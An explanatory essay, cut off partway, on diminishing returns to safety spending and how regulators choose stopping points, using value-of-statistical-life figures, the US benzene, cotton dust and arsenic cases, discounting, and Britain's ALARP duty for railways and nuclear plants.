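# Diminishing returns to safety investment: when further risk reduction stops being worth its cost, and how regulators decide

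## Why each further step of safety tends to cost more and achieve less

Diminishing returns to safety investment is the tendency of successive safety measures to cost more and achieve less. The first precautions against a hazard are usually cheap and remove much of the danger. Later ones can only reduce the danger that remains, and they often require more expensive equipment or slower work. Eventually, a further precaution may reduce the risk by too little to justify its cost. For decades, regulators of drinking water, railways and nuclear plants have had to decide where that point lies, and people who write rules for advanced AI now face the same decision.

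A few terms recur in all these fields. *Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be; for hazards that kill, the usual measure is expected deaths per year. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains with existing safety measures in place. The *marginal cost* of a measure is the extra cost of adding it, and its *marginal benefit* is the extra harm it prevents. A *stopping rule* is a test for when a risk needs no further reduction.

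### Five measures against one hazard

Suppose that a hazard kills 100 people a year and that engineers can offer five measures against it, which a regulator takes in order.

| Measure | Cost per year | Deaths it prevents per year | Deaths remaining | Cost per death it prevents | Average cost per death prevented so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10m | 60 | 40 | $0.17m | $0.17m |
| 2 | $40m | 20 | 20 | $2m | $0.6m |
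| 3 | $100m | 10 | 10 | $10m | $1.7m |
| 4 | $300m | 5 | 5 | $60m | $4.7m |
| 5 | $1bn | 2 | 3 | $500m | $14.9m |

Even the last of the five measures prevents two deaths a year, but it costs about 3,000 times as much per death prevented as the first.

This pattern has two causes. First, anyone with a choice takes the cheapest measures first, which leaves the expensive ones for last. Second, each measure leaves less risk for the next one to reduce. Measures 2, 3 and 4 each halve the remaining deaths, but measure 2 prevents 20 deaths and measure 4 only five. An advocate could still truthfully say that any of the three "halves the risk".

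Even when every safety step is identical, returns diminish because each step leaves less risk for the next to remove. Baker (1999), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis*, works through a medical case from a 1975 article by Neuhauser and Lewicki. The American Cancer Society then recommended six successive stool tests for colon cancer, each of which catches 11 cancers in 12. Among 10,000 people, 72 of whom have cancer, the first test finds 66 cancers at $1,175 each. The sixth finds about 0.0003 of a cancer, at a rate of $47 million per cancer, because the earlier tests have left hardly any to find. The cost per cancer rises even though the total cost of each round falls from $77,550 to $12,494 as people who test positive drop out.

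The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, so that a cancer missed once is as likely as any other to show up next time. Tumours that seldom bleed would break that assumption, so the exact figure of $47 million shouldn't be relied on. The average cost over all six rounds is only $2,441 per cancer, which makes it easy to overlook how much the sixth round costs for each extra cancer it finds. Similarly, the first four measures in the table above cost an average of $4.7 million per death prevented, although the fourth measure alone costs $60 million per death prevented. A decision about whether to take the next step should therefore be based on the cost and benefit of that step, rather than on the average.

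To decide where to stop, the regulator also needs a figure for what preventing a death is worth. Governments call this the *value of a statistical life* (VSL), the amount they will spend on small risk reductions that together should prevent one death. With a VSL of $13 million, the third measure passes at $10 million per death prevented, and the fourth fails at $60 million. The regulator stops there, knowingly accepting the ten deaths a year that remain. That is uncomfortable, and the case for it depends on what else the $300 million for the fourth measure could do. If $2 million can still prevent a death from other hazards, the same money would prevent 150 deaths there instead of five here.

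### Where the value of a statistical life comes from

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is based on what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to cut their own chance of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the VSL in that group is $10 million. The name misleads many people, but no agency is pricing a particular person. It does not follow from the example that anyone would accept $10 million to die, or that the group would pay only that much to save a known person from certain death.

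Economists estimate the value people place on preventing one expected death in several ways. Some compare wages. If a job carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death a year and pays $1,300 a year more than a similar safe job, then 10,000 such workers together receive an extra $13 million for one expected death. Other economists look at what people pay for smoke detectors or optional safety equipment in cars, or ask people directly in surveys. All of these methods deal with small risks, which the EPA puts at up to about 1 in 1,000 a year, so the resulting figure is a poor guide to the value of preventing catastrophic or irreversible harms.

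The invented $13 million is close to the values US departments now use. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version effective since March 2026, gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The US health department's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central estimate of $14.1 million, with low and high estimates of $6.6 million and $21.5 million. The health department started from a review of studies of what people will pay to reduce their risk of death, then raised the results to account for inflation and rising incomes.

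The high VSL estimate is more than three times the low one, but the choice between them changes the result for only one of the five measures in the example. The third measure, which costs $10 million per death prevented, fails at the low figure and passes at the high one. The fourth fails even at the high figure, because its cost per death prevented is nearly three times that figure.

When a measure adds only a short time to each life, analysts use a value per year of life. Kearsley divides $14.1 million by 23.1, the remaining life years of a 40-year-old discounted at 3% a year, and gets $611,000. The economist W. Kip Viscusi uses labour-market data and the same discount rate to estimate a value of $600,000 to $800,000 (abstract reproduced in Solum (2026), *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year*).

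Whether to use such figures at all is politically disputed. In January 2026, GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* reported that the agency would no longer count the dollar value of the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, two common air pollutants. Economists replied in Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that such analyses have always involved uncertainty and that the EPA was departing from its own guidelines. Leaving out the dollar value does not make the comparison neutral, because even the first measure in the example, which prevents 60 deaths for $10 million, would then be recorded as a $10 million cost with no monetary benefit.

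### The argument that every little bit helps

The usual argument for a fourth or fifth safety measure is that the regulator should adopt it because it would lower the risk, and a lower risk is better than a higher one.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also requires that adopting the measure doesn't mean giving up something better. The $300 million measure in the example doesn't meet that condition if the money could prevent 150 deaths elsewhere.

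The missing premise is often true, and then every little bit does help. A measure may be so cheap that it displaces nothing important. The remaining risk may be so large that one more step still prevents many deaths for the money, as the second measure does. Or there may be no better use for the resources. An inspector who is already on site with an hour to spare, for example, may as well check one more valve. In such cases "we have done enough already" is the bad argument, and a regulator who stops early allows preventable deaths for a small saving.

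It is hard to determine what else the money spent on a safety measure could have achieved. Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, collected estimates for 587 American life-saving measures. The median medical measure cost $19,000 per year of life saved, the median measure against injuries $48,000, and the median control on toxic substances $2.8 million. Thirty years of inflation would roughly double those figures, but the medical median would still be far below the $611,000 that the health department now uses, and the median for toxic substances far above it. In a follow-up study, Tengs and John Graham calculated that shifting the same resources to the most effective measures would save 60,200 more lives a year.

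Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, disputed that number. Of the 90 environmental measures in the follow-up study, the EPA had never implemented 79, many of them because they cost too much. Tengs and Graham nonetheless treated at least 59 of these as wholly or partly in force, so their calculation reallocated money that nobody was spending. Tengs replied that firms might have taken some of the measures without a rule, as the experts she had consulted believed. Heinzerling found this implausible, and she seems right, because companies rarely volunteer for controls that cost millions of dollars per year of life saved. She also objected that the studies counted only lives and no other benefits of a cleaner environment.

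Her criticism seriously weakens the claim that strict rules kill people by using up money that would have saved others. A firm that avoids spending $300 million on a safety measure does not give the money to a hospital, or to the charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends, even though GiveWell estimates that malaria nets avert a young child's death for about $7,000. Driesen (2001), in *Getting Our Priorities Straight*, similarly pressed the reformers to explain what it means to say that regulation has the wrong priorities.

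The test against the VSL survives this objection because it doesn't require the money to go to another safety measure. As the EPA points out, the public pays for most rules through higher prices or taxes, and the VSL is an estimate of how much other spending people would give up for a small gain in safety. A measure that costs $60 million per death prevented takes more from them than they would choose to pay, whatever else they would do with the money. However, the test can't rank measures under a fixed budget. The third measure passes at $10 million per death prevented, but an agency with only $100 million left should prefer to prevent 50 deaths at $2 million each if it can.

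The best-known example of an expensive last step comes from a waste dump near Kingston, New Hampshire. Breyer (1990) wrote the appeal court's opinion in *United States v. Ottati & Goss Inc*. A chemical company had spent about $2.6 million cleaning the soil. The EPA wanted lower concentrations of two groups of pollutants, PCBs and volatile organic compounds, which would have cost another $9.3 million. For the volatile compounds, evidence before the court put the lifetime cancer risk at about one in 100,000 at seven parts per million, and close to one in a million at the EPA's preferred standard of one part per million. For the stricter standard on these compounds to prevent one cancer, about 111,000 people would each have to be exposed for a lifetime, at a site of less than six acres.

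Breyer later made the case famous in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* as an example of the problem of "the last 10 percent". The original clean-up had left the soil safe for children who ate a little of it on 70 days a year. The extra money would have raised that to 245 days, but the site was a swamp where no children played. Flatt, reviewing the book, thought the ridicule was undeserved, because small children swallow soil from their hands, like swamps, and return to the same places for as long as the weather allows, which in New England is much closer to 245 days than to 70.

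Breyer's own opinion contains a stronger reason for caution. The court accepted the laxer standard of five to ten parts per million for the volatile compounds but sent that part of the case back because the company had not met it. In 33 of 62 test pits, the soil exceeded ten parts per million, often by ten times or more. So part of the supposed last step was unfinished work from an earlier one. Before invoking diminishing returns, a regulator should make sure that the cheap measures are working in practice.

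Zubler (1994), reviewing *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, quotes Christopher DeMuth, a budget official under President Reagan, who thought that regulators fear "above all a conspicuous disaster within their jurisdiction". He thought they therefore require the removal of 95% of a risk even when removing 90% would cost half as much, so the last five points cost as much as the first 90. Officials take the blame for a visible accident, while other people pay to prevent it in amounts so small that they hardly notice.

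### When a measure adds a risk of its own

The argument's first premise can also be false. A *risk-risk trade-off* is a measure that lowers one risk while raising another. Zubler takes an example from Breyer's book, in which rules on sewage disposal would save one life every five years. The rules would also push operators towards burning the waste, causing two additional cancer deaths a year, or ten for each life saved.

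Such side effects matter most for the last measures in the sequence, where the benefit is small. If each of the five measures in the example also caused three deaths a year in some other way, the first would still save a net 57 lives a year and be well worth its cost. The fifth would cost $1 billion a year and cause one more death a year than it prevented, but an agency that counted only deaths from the hazard it regulates would record it as a success.

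### When the last step brings the largest gain

Returns do not always diminish, because some protections work only once they are complete. Imagine a sea wall in four sections, each costing $50 million a year, that prevents 80 deaths a year when finished and none while any gap remains. A regulator who judged each section separately would reject the first, which costs $50 million and saves nobody, and so would never start the wall. The whole wall costs $2.5 million per death prevented, which easily passes a cost-benefit test. Once three sections stand, adding the fourth costs only about $0.6 million per death prevented.

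Disease eradication is partly an exception to diminishing returns. Giving What We Can, an organisation that promotes effective charity, estimates that the smallpox campaign of 1967 to 1979 cost $300 million and has since saved at least 50 million lives. If the campaign had stopped with a few pockets of infection left, the virus could have spread again and countries would have had to keep vaccinating. Each case near the end may well have been expensive to find, but finding the last of them secured the gains from all the earlier work.

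When safety measures depend on each other, the marginal test still applies, but the regulator has to treat them as a single step and compare the cost of the whole set with what it achieves.

### Rules for stopping

Regulators have adopted several rules for when to stop, and these lead to different stopping points for the same five measures. Under a fixed limit, risk may not exceed a set level, so a limit of five deaths a year would require the fourth measure, whatever it cost. Cost-benefit analysis compares a measure's costs and benefits, in money as far as possible, and with a VSL of $13 million it stops after the third. The test of gross disproportion, which governs safety on British railways, goes further and requires measures unless their cost far outweighs the gain. A technical feasibility rule requires whatever the industry is able to do, which might mean all five. A screening threshold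 sets a level of risk or a size of activity below which a rule requires little or no further analysis or action, so regulators might never draw up a table of measures for a hazard expected to kill one person in a century.

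## Benzene and arsenic: how US law decides that a chemical limit is strict enough

Congress has written different tests into different statutes for how strict a chemical limit must be, so the limit depends partly on where people are exposed to the chemical. For factories, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) must show that a risk is significant and then require the industry to reduce it as far as feasible. For outdoor air, the EPA must protect public health without considering cost. For tap water, the EPA may choose a laxer limit if the benefits of the strictest achievable one don't justify the costs.

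### Benzene and the "significant risk" test

Benzene, an industrial solvent and a component of petrol, causes leukaemia. In 1978 OSHA cut the legal limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Most of the evidence of harm came from workers who had breathed far more than 10 parts per million, and OSHA did not estimate how many deaths the cut would prevent. Its policy was to assume that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe and to set the limit at the lowest level industry could reach, largely regardless of the size of the benefit.

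Industry groups sued, and the Supreme Court decided the case in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). By OSHA's own figures, the new limit would reduce benzene exposure for about 35,000 workers, but the cost per worker would vary widely by industry. Protecting the roughly 24,450 who made rubber would initially cost about $1,390 each, while protecting the 300 at refineries that produced benzene would cost about $82,000 each.

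The appeals court had already struck the limit down. By the Supreme Court's account, it held that OSHA had no power to pursue "absolutely risk-free workplaces regardless of costs", and that a limit's benefits had to bear a reasonable relationship to its costs. The Supreme Court agreed that the limit was invalid but did not decide the question of costs. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a plurality, the largest group of justices on the winning side but not a majority of the Court. He reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk, so before OSHA issues any limit, it must find that present exposure poses a significant risk and that the new limit would reduce it.

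Stevens gave two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour with 2% benzene significant. The plurality left OSHA to choose a point between these two figures, which differ by a factor of a million. OSHA has since treated one death per 1,000 workers over a working lifetime as clearly significant.

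Lewis Powell, another Supreme Court justice, thought OSHA had in effect found the risk significant when it wrote that the number of cancers prevented "may be appreciable" and that the hazard justified the substantial costs. But he did not think the evidence supported that finding.

The ruling delayed the limit but didn't change it. OSHA estimated the leukaemia risk in numbers and adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987. For seven years after the ruling, employers could legally expose workers to ten times that concentration. The demand for evidence was reasonable, but while OSHA gathered it, workers bore the risk that the old limit was too weak.

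A test of significance also has a weakness, because it is based only on the risk to each person, not on the number of people exposed or the cost of protecting them. If ten workers each face a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, the expected number of deaths is 0.01. If 300 million people each face a one-in-a-million chance, the expected number is 300. A regulator who used only the individual odds might act on the workers' risk and dismiss the public's, even if removing the public's risk cost very little.

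### Cotton dust and outdoor air: limits without cost-benefit analysis

In *American Textile Mfrs. Inst. v. Donovan* (1981), the Supreme Court decided how far OSHA must go to reduce a risk once it has found that the risk is significant. OSHA had restricted cotton dust, which causes a disabling lung disease, in textile mills, and the industry wanted the agency to show that the benefits were worth the cost. The Christian Science Monitor's *High court bucks Reagan policy in cotton-dust ruling* reported that the industry estimated the cost at $2.5 billion and OSHA estimated it at about $500 million.

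The Supreme Court sided with OSHA by five votes to three. The statute requires the agency to protect workers' health "to the extent feasible", and the Court read "feasible" in its ordinary sense of "capable of being done". On this reading, Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it passed the law and had put workers' health first, so OSHA could not be required to weigh them again.

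Under this rule, cost still matters, but only in deciding what an industry can afford. A prosperous industry with few workers may therefore have to spend much more per life saved than a struggling one with many. The rule does spare the agency from putting a monetary value on deaths that it can't count reliably. But the cotton dust estimates differed by a factor of five, so the cost of compliance can be hard to establish too.

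The Clean Air Act goes further and excludes even that form of cost when the EPA sets national air-quality standards. The agency must set them at the level "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the Act bars the EPA from considering the cost of implementing the standards, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Upholds EPA Standard-Setting Under the Clean Air Act* explains. States can consider costs later, when they decide which polluters must cut their emissions.

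Such a rule seems to have no stopping point if a pollutant does some harm at every concentration. Stephen Breyer, by then a Supreme Court justice, addressed this problem in a separate opinion. He agreed that the Act excludes costs but denied that it demands the removal of all risk, because the head of the EPA has to judge how much protection public health requires. That discretion lets the agency accept some risk, but it also means that officials may consider cost without recording it. When the EPA lowered the annual standard for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre in 2024, it had to defend the choice of 9 on health grounds alone. A federal appeals court upheld the new standard in June 2026, according to *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks* (Jones, 2026).

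### Arsenic: the cost of each tightening

Drinking water is the case in which Congress most clearly told the EPA to consider the added costs and benefits of tightening a limit further. Arsenic gets into groundwater from rock, and drinking it over many years can cause bladder and lung cancer. The legal limit had been 50 micrograms per litre since 1975, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arsenic in Drinking Water*.

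Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, the EPA first sets a health goal, which for arsenic is zero. It then finds the feasible level closest to that goal, which was 3 micrograms per liter. Until 1996 it would have had to set the limit at that level. Amendments passed that year let the agency choose a laxer limit if the benefits at the feasible level would not justify the costs, and require it to compare the extra costs and benefits of each alternative. Before the arsenic rule, the agency had used this power only once, for uranium.

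In June 2000 the EPA proposed a limit of 5 micrograms. In January 2001 it set the limit at 10, after revising its estimates of both cost and risk. The figures below come from the EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations; Arsenic* (2001), except for the last column, which divides the extra cost by the extra deaths prevented. They are annual amounts, with costs in 1999 dollars and spread over time at a 3% interest rate. "Extra" means compared with the next less strict limit, starting from 50.

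| Limit (micrograms per litre) | Total cost | Total priced benefits | Extra cost | Extra priced benefits | Extra fatal cancers prevented | Extra cost per fatal cancer prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $66.8m | $66.2m–$75.3m | $66.8m | $66.2m–$75.3m | 10.2–11.3 | $5.9m–$6.5m |
| 10 | $180.4m | $139.6m–$197.7m | $113.6m | $73.4m–$122.4m | 11.1–18.5 | $6.1m–$10.2m |
| 5 | $414.8m | $191.1m–$355.6m | $234.4m | $51.5m–$157.9m | 7.8–23.9 | $9.8m–$30.1m |
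| 3 | $697.8m | $213.8m–$490.9m | $283.0m | $22.7m–$135.4m | 3.5–20.4 | $13.9m–$80.9m |

The EPA valued each death prevented at $6.1 million and each non-fatal cancer at $607,000. The last column slightly overstates the cost of saving a life, because the same money also prevents non-fatal cancers.

Lowering the arsenic limit from 50 to 20 micrograms per liter yields benefits roughly equal to its costs. Going from 20 to 10 yields benefits about $9 million a year above costs on the high estimate of benefits, but about $40 million below costs on the low one. Going from 10 to 5 costs more than it yields on both estimates, by $77 million to $183 million a year, and the gap is larger for the step from 5 to 3.

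Costs climb so steeply because each stricter limit requires more water systems to install treatment. Yet on the high estimate, going from 10 to 5 would prevent 23.9 deaths a year, more than any other step in the table. Someone who looked only at lives saved would therefore have no reason to stop at 10.

Here too, averages are misleading. At a limit of 5, the high estimate of total benefits covers 86% of total costs. But the benefits of tightening the limit from 10 to 5 cover only 67% of the added cost. The overall figure is higher because it includes the gains from the earlier steps.

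These comparisons leave out effects that the EPA could not put a price on, including skin and prostate cancer, heart disease and damage to the nervous system. The statute requires the agency to consider these effects, and it relied on them in defending its limit of 10. It also argued that its cancer estimates were probably too high, partly because they drew on a rural Taiwanese population whose diet and health differed from Americans'. The first argument favours a stricter limit and the second a laxer one, so the EPA may have used each only when it helped its case.

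On the table's low estimates, 10 is the right place to stop if the unpriced effects are worth at least $40 million a year for the step from 20 to 10 and less than $183 million a year for the step from 10 to 5. On the high estimates, 10 is justified even without the unpriced effects, and going on to 5 would be justified only if they were worth at least $77 million a year. These ranges are wide, so the choice of 10 looks reasonable unless the unpriced harms are very large.

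The EPA asked separately whether households could afford treatment. It treated water as affordable if the bill stayed below 2.5% of median household income. Bills in smaller systems then took less than 0.8%, so a typical bill could triple and still pass. The test is therefore little help in deciding when to stop tightening a limit, since a household may be able to afford a measure that gives it almost no benefit.

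### How far the benefit estimate can move

The new Bush administration suspended the arsenic rule in the spring of 2001, which drew strong opposition. In one national poll, 56% of respondents opposed the decision and 34% approved. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thought that people were reasoning as "intuitive toxicologists", who consider a poison unsafe at any dose. In October the EPA announced that it would not delay the rule further, and the limit of 10 parts per billion took effect.

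*The Arithmetic of Arsenic* (Sunstein, 2001) found that reasonable assumptions could put the lives saved at 0 to 112 a year and the benefits at zero to $560 million. The draft's introduction gives a different range for the benefits, $10 million to $1.2 billion. The EPA's cost estimate of roughly $200 million a year falls well within both ranges. Sunstein concluded that there was "no obviously right decision", so the study did not show that the public was wrong about the limit.

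Much of the range comes from uncertainty about what arsenic does at low doses. Researchers can measure cancer in people who drank heavily contaminated water, but the effect at 10 or 20 micrograms is too small to measure directly. The EPA assumed that risk falls in proportion to dose. Critics writing for the Cato Institute argued that risk instead follows a curve and is almost zero at doses the body can metabolise. If they are right, most of the deaths in the table would not occur, and even the limit of 20 is hard to defend.

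The benefits could also be higher than the EPA estimated. Sunstein's $560 million is 2.8 times the EPA's high estimate for a limit of 10. If the benefits of every step grew by the same factor, even lowering the limit from 5 to 3 would pass the marginal test, with about $380 million in benefits against $283 million in costs. The test's result depends on the benefit estimate, and for arsenic the plausible estimates support anything from leaving the limit at 50 to cutting it to 3.

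Sunstein still thought cost-benefit analysis worthwhile, because it shows which assumptions people disagree about. He wanted judges to defer to agencies on where to set a limit, since a capable lawyer could attack any limit as too strict or too lax. He also objected to a single national limit, because a treatment plant costs far more per household in a village than in a city, so the sensible limit differs from place to place. The statute did not let the EPA concentrate on the water systems where treatment would do the most good.

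### Whether a later death should count for less

Another large source of variation is time. Reducing arsenic today may prevent a death 20 years from now, and economists usually *discount* future benefits, counting them for less the later they arrive. A death prevented in 20 years counts as 0.55 of a death prevented now at a discount rate of 3% a year, and as 0.26 at 7%.

For the arsenic limit of 10 parts per billion, the EPA valued the deaths prevented at $130 million to $182 million a year without discounting. With a 20-year delay and a small adjustment for rising incomes, that fell to $73 million to $103 million at a 3% discount rate, and $34 million to $48 million at 7%. The agency's science advisers recommended discounting in the main analysis. The EPA refused, saying that nobody knew how long arsenic cancers take to develop, and reported the discounted figures separately.

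The same choice affects the tables that rank safety measures by cost per life saved. In the survey by Tengs and colleagues, some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. They adjusted the published estimates to make them comparable, and discounted future years of life as well as future costs. Discounting years of life makes controls on toxic substances look worse compared with medicine, because a medical treatment often saves someone now, while a chemical limit prevents a cancer decades later.

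Lisa Heinzerling, who criticized the follow-up study over rules that the EPA had never adopted, had earlier challenged discounting in *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998). She examined a widely quoted table by the government economist John Morrall and argued that much of the extreme cost it attributed to environmental rules came from his discounting of future lives. She objected to discounting lives at all, since a person who dies of cancer in 20 years loses no less than one who dies today.

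Defenders of discounting reply that the money could also be invested and spent later. At 3% interest, $10 million set aside today becomes $18 million in 20 years, which could prevent almost twice as many deaths. An analyst who discounted costs but not lives would always prefer to postpone a life-saving programme, and so would never start one. This is a good argument against ignoring time altogether, although it assumes that someone will actually set the money aside.

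Even if Heinzerling is right about discounting, it cannot explain the whole gap. Discounting at 7% over a 20-year delay makes a measure look about four times as expensive per life saved, but in the survey, the median control on toxic substances cost almost 150 times as much per year of life saved as the median medical measure.

Other adjustments could cancel the effect of discounting. People may dread cancer more than sudden death, and the EPA cited work by the legal scholar Richard Revesz suggesting that this dread alone might double the value of preventing a cancer death. Doubling would raise the discounted value above the original $6.1 million under every delay and discount rate the agency tried. The choice of rate remains political. Executive Order 14192, signed in January 2025, required the White House budget office to bring back its 2003 guidance, which uses rates of 3% and 7%, in place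 of a 2023 version with a lower rate.

### What happens when an agency stops pricing a benefit

The transport and health departments still put a dollar value on the deaths their rules are expected to prevent, but the EPA has stopped doing so for fine particles and ozone. The change came with a rule on gas-burning turbines on 12 January 2026, according to *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reports that the change covers all proposals from the EPA's air office.

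The agency says that earlier analyses gave the public a false sense of precision. It will keep estimating emissions but will not put a price on their effects until it is "confident enough in the modeling" (quoted in Carrier Management, 2026). A spokesperson told Axios that not pricing a health effect does not mean ignoring it (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026).

The arsenic estimates show that false precision is a fair concern, but the EPA addressed it in 2001 by publishing a range and showing how the range changed with the assumptions. Omitting the benefit estimate altogether creates a worse problem. Without it, tightening the arsenic limit from 50 to 20, which roughly pays for itself, would have looked like a loss of $66.8 million a year. The agency would also have had to choose among limits of 20, 10, 5 and 3 by cost alone, which would always lead it to the laxest limit.

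Officials can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that unpriced benefits are large enough to justify whatever limit they prefer. In both cases it helps to work out how large the unpriced benefit would have to be to change the decision, as with the $40 million for arsenic, and then ask whether a benefit that large is plausible.

The EPA's own 2024 analysis had put the turbine rule's benefits at $27 million to $92 million a year, according to *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air*. The sums are much larger for other rules. In *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (Resources for the Future, November 2026), Neal Fann and colleagues estimated that repealing standards for cars and power plants would add about $780 billion in harm from air pollution, on top of the damage to the climate. That figure comes from a model and depends on some of the methods that the EPA now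 distrusts, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for zero to be a better estimate.

This change in accounting does not affect the national standard for fine particles, because the 2001 ruling bars the EPA from considering costs when it sets that standard. Jones reports that a federal court has ordered the EPA to decide by 6 February 2027 which areas meet the limit of 9 micrograms. States with areas that fail will have to reduce pollution, and if the EPA has weakened the limits on turbines and power plants, other polluters will have to make more of the cuts, possibly at higher cost.

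## British railways: reducing risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate

British law applies one duty to almost every workplace hazard, including those on railways, in factories and at nuclear plants. Whoever creates a risk must make it *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), which means adopting every safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Cost is therefore a factor, unlike when the EPA sets American air-quality standards, but it carries less weight than safety.

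### The origin of the duty

The test comes from a lawsuit against the National Coal Board by the widow of a miner named Edwards, who died when part of an underground roadway gave way. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such roadway secure. An owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that securing them had not been reasonably practicable, according to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary by the legal advice charity CASCAIDr.

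In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal explained what "reasonably practicable" meant. Lord Justice Asquith described the owner weighing the amount of risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The law excuses the owner only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". Asquith also thought "reasonably practicable" was a narrower term than "physically possible". The US Supreme Court later took nearly the opposite view of "feasible" in the cotton dust case, reading it as "capable of being done".

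The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 extended the duty to employers in general, who must protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". As under the mining law, an employer in court has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Lack of money is no excuse, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which enforces the duty at nuclear sites, ignores whether an operator can afford a measure. The American feasibility test, by contrast, depends on what the industry can bear.

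### Three bands of risk

The judges in *Edwards* did not say how much risk is unacceptable whatever the cost of reducing it, or how little is too small to need further reduction. In 1987, an inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on both questions. HSE did so for nuclear plants. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* extended the scheme to all industries in 2001.

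| Band | A person's risk of death per year | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity must become safer or stop, except in extraordinary cases |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The activity may go on if the risk is ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in a million | The duty still applies, but regulators do not usually press for more |

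The upper limit of 1 in 1,000 a year is lax. A worker who faced that risk for 45 years would have a chance of more than 4% of dying from the job, whereas OSHA considers a risk of 1 in 1,000 over a whole working life clearly significant. Few British workers face risks near the limit, so nearly all the protection has to come from the ALARP duty in the middle band.

The duty also avoids a weakness in the American test of significant risk, which ignores how many people are exposed. Once a risk is in the middle band, a measure's benefit is the total for everyone it protects, so reducing a small risk to millions of passengers can justify a large expense.

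### How to calculate gross disproportion

When an operator uses numbers, it divides the cost of a measure by the value of the harm the measure would prevent, then compares the result with a *disproportion factor*. According to UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline operators' summary of HSE's view, the measure is not worth doing if the result exceeds the factor.

Suppose a railway could fit a barrier for £3 million that would last 30 years and prevent, on average, one death every 50 years. Over its life it would prevent 0.6 deaths. If the railway values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £1.2 million (leaving aside discounting and injuries), and the cost is 2.5 times the benefit. Under plain cost-benefit analysis, the railway would not fit the barrier, because the cost may not exceed the benefit (a factor of 1). It would not fit the barrier with a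 factor of 2 either, but it would have to with a factor of 3, because the cost is less than three times the benefit.

No statute sets the disproportion factor. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* states only that it should rise with the risk. A much-quoted rule of thumb from the nuclear inspectorate's evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry is a factor of up to 3 for workers, and for the public 2 where the risk is low and 10 where it is high. The nuclear industry today usually interprets this as a factor of 10 at the top of the tolerable band, falling to 1 at the bottom.

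The choice of factor can change which of the five invented measures an operator must take against a hazard that kills 100 people a year. At $13 million per death prevented, the fourth measure costs about 4.6 times its benefit, so the operator would have to take it under a factor of 10 but not under a factor of 3. The fifth costs about 38 times its benefit, so the operator would not have to take it under either factor.

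Jones-Lee and Aven (2011), in *ALARP*, examined how this reading of the duty conflicts with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The objection to a factor above 1 is that the value of a statistical life already reflects what people would pay for their own safety, so a factor of 3 means spending three times as much on their behalf. But the operator usually does the calculation, saves money if the measure is rejected, and exposes other people to the danger if the estimate is wrong. That seems a good reason for a modest margin. It is a weaker reason for a factor of 10, especially if the analyst has already chosen pessimistic estimates of the risk.

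HSE also bars operators from using cost-benefit analysis to avoid *relevant good practice*, the established precautions for a given kind of hazard, unless their alternative is clearly at least as effective. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that good practice settles the great majority of cases, and that formal calculation is mostly for high hazards and new or complex situations.

### Automatic train protection

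The best-known test of the duty on the railways began with the crash at Clapham Junction in London in December 1988, which killed 35 people. Anthony Hidden, the barrister who led the inquiry, recommended that British Rail, the state operator, install *automatic train protection* across its network within five years of choosing a system. Equipment on the train would calculate the highest safe speed from the signals and speed limits ahead, and brake the train if the driver exceeded it.

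Train protection would not have prevented the Clapham crash, because a loose wire had stopped a signal from turning red and the system relies on signals being correct. Two crashes in March 1989, at Purley and Bellgrove, were better evidence for it, because drivers had passed red signals. The two crashes killed seven people in total.

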